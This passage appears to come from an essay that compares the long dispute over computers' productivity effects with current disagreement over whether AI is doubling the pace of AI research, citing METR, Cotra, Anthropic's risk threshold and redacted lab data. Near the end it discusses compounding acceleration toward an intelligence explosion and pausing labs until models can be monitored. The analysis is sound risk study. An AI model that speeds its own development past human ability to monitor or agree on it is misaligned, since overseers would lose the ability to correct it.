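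Evidence has already narrowed the possibilities. In spring 2026, soon after Mythos appeared, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* listed four explanations for the model's unusually high score. It might be a fluke, or the result of an unusually large increase in training compute. Models might have learned general skills that carry over to longer tasks. Or AI might have made researchers much more productive. Todd thought the first two most plausible. Half a year later, the fast pace had continued for too long to look like a fluke, and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. METR and nostalgebraist disagree roughly over the two explanations that remain.

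Davidson points out that doubts about AI's role do not cast doubt on the faster progress itself. If AI has not greatly increased the amount of research, each unit of research must be producing more progress than people thought. Both readings give reason to expect faster progress.

### What could settle the cause?

A laboratory can run experiments that no government could run on an economy, such as randomly assigning some teams an older model for a month and comparing their results with those of other teams. Some teams might refuse, as many developers in METR's programming trials refused to work without AI. The experiment would also measure only how much the teams produced. The company as a whole might gain much less if the faster teams ended up waiting for the same chips.

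Records of who made each improvement would also help. In a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, Cunningham and Rush counted five contributions credited to AI, which made up a fairly small part of the total progress. They found no clear acceleration in any of the seven series on algorithms they tracked. But the public record may miss the most important cases, because laboratories have reasons to keep better training methods secret. Even complete records would not show how soon people would have found the same improvements without AI.

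Another check is to work out how much help researchers must be getting. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the fact that models improve through both better methods and more training compute. If AI doubled overall progress by improving methods alone, methods would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share, Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times. Improving methods in turn takes both researchers' labour and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally,

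speed of improving methods = √(research labour × experimental computing power)

With the same chips, doubling the speed takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times, because the easiest improvements are already gone.

Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times, which fits Cotra's calculation. But according to Todd, when staff reported a fourfold gain in the spring, Greenblatt put the true figure at about 1.6. That would have sped up overall progress by only about 1.2 times. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, concluded that a staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and framing. Even people within METR disagree with Kwa's argument that Anthropic's increased code output implies more than a twofold gain for individual researchers. Cotra's calculation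 shows what would have to be true if AI caused the acceleration, but staff estimates are too unreliable to confirm that it is true.

Computing power will keep complicating the dispute because companies keep buying chips while AI does more of the research. Growth accounting can't separate the effects of the two without the laboratories' private figures.

### Private data, changing tests and interested parties

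Economists argued over statistics that were poor but public. Anthropic removed evidence from METR's assessment, including, as Cotra notes, the reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration. Outsiders therefore have to decide how far to trust METR, which took no payment for the assessment apart from free use of Claude.

Companies have begun to publish more. Pachocki wrote that releasing OpenAI's loss record would help competitors, but that shared safety measures were more urgent. The record appeared on 22 November. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham published their analysis two days later, and gw soon offered a rival explanation. Kaplan released Anthropic's curve on 4 December. The next day METR published a note suggesting why loss and the capability indexes had diverged, though Techkoll says the note was less thoroughly reviewed than METR's usual research. These publications all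 appeared within two weeks, whereas Brynjolfsson's 1993 review of the computer evidence was printed fifteen months after it was completed.

Researchers may answer each other quickly and still lack a stable measure. Todd estimated that Mythos could complete tasks of about 40 hours half the time, but the longest task in METR's test took 30 hours. Researchers have to replace tests that become too easy, and each replacement makes it harder to compare new models with old ones. Several indexes may also start rising faster together because companies train models for the same kinds of test, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

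The people with the best data also have the most at stake. Anthropic's policy on AI risk includes a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. As Cotra summarises it, progress must be twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much to research, and AI must be a plausible cause. Applying the threshold therefore requires both detection and attribution.

In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but it said it might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR judged the risk of catastrophe low in its *Review of the "Risks from automated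 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but thought the July models might already have crossed the threshold.

By November Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it might "imminently" meet the threshold, while Cotra thought it already had. Estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9, a range too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so much of this disagreement is about how to describe an uncertain number. Anthropic also has reasons to favor either answer, since rapid progress may attract investors but crossing its own threshold invites scrutiny.

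Pachocki has proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and stop at each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. If loss helped determine when a company could continue, people would have more reason to argue about how to measure it.

### How long might each stage take?

The AI estimates below are rough judgements made for this comparison, not published forecasts. They count from late 2025, when Anthropic's progress sped up.

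| Stage | Computers | AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Until the gains exist | 8 years | Over at Anthropic; up to 1 year for the field |
| Until most experts detect them | 5 years | 1 to 3 years |
| Until most experts agree on the main cause | 2 to 3 years | 1 to 4 more years |
| Total | About 15 years | About 2 to 8 years |

The detection estimate starts from the 1.1 and 2.6 years in the Bayesian example with annual noise and adds some time for arguments over which index to use. Experts could agree about Anthropic well before they agree about the whole field.

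It is harder to estimate how long the dispute over attribution will last. One year might be enough if a large laboratory ran a good experiment and released the results, or if progress slowed as soon as the supposed backlog ran out. Four years seems more realistic if outsiders can only compare laboratories, as Stiroh compared industries. He had 61 industries to compare, but there are only a few leading laboratories, and they copy one another's methods. If companies keep the important data private and the competing explanations continue to predict the same pace of progress, there may never be agreement.

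### Objections to the comparison

Computers are a single case, and people remember it partly because computers eventually raised productivity. If a technology never raised productivity, there would be no date when the gains appeared, and the argument over it might fade. The fifteen years are therefore weak evidence of how long it takes to recognise a technology that fails. One case also can't show how much such disputes vary in length. Mokyr's warning about historical analogies applies here too.

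But economists have faced similar problems more than once. The Council of Economic Advisers took about six years to recognise the full slowdown of 1973, close to the five years that forecasters needed after 1995. The cause was harder to identify, and Griliches still called the slowdown largely unexplained in 1994, two decades after it began. Taking about five years to detect a change in productivity growth looks fairly typical, but economists may have been unusually lucky to explain part of the post-1995 change so soon after 2000.

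Another objection is that economists were measuring a whole economy, in which computers were a small part. AI laboratories are a few organisations that use AI in much of their work, so any effect should be easier to see, which favours a shorter dispute. On the other hand, AI research has no agreed unit of measurement comparable to output per hour, which could prolong the dispute.

The precedent someone chooses may depend on what they already believe. Writers usually apply Solow's paradox to AI in the economy, as Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson did in Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn’t Technology Sped Up Productivity?*. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disagreements over whether AI will transform society come more from views of technological history than from technical facts. Their examples include the historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated from the growth of coal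 production and predicted in 1909 that progress would become practically infinite by 2025. If Fisher and Severini are right, sceptics will choose the computer paradox and enthusiasts exponential curves, and better data may persuade neither. But they are writing about AI's long-run effect on society. Whether a laboratory improved its models twice as fast last year is a narrower question, and the reaction to METR's report shows that evidence can change at least some people's minds about it.

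The most serious objection is that AI could advance faster than people reach agreement. Cotra argues that better AI speeds up researchers, who then build better AI sooner. If the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to AI far beyond human ability within a year. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Davidson agrees that the twofold speed-up rules out some economists' strongest claims about bottlenecks, but thinks a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later.

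Very fast progress would be easier to detect. If the change became three times as large and the noise stayed the same, each observation would provide nine times as much evidence. But people would have less time to use that evidence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares a tenfold acceleration of technology to a world in which technology advances at its usual pace but people are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Forecasters took five years to recognise the productivity revival. Five years would contain fifty years of progress at ten times the old pace, or ten years of progress at twice the old pace.
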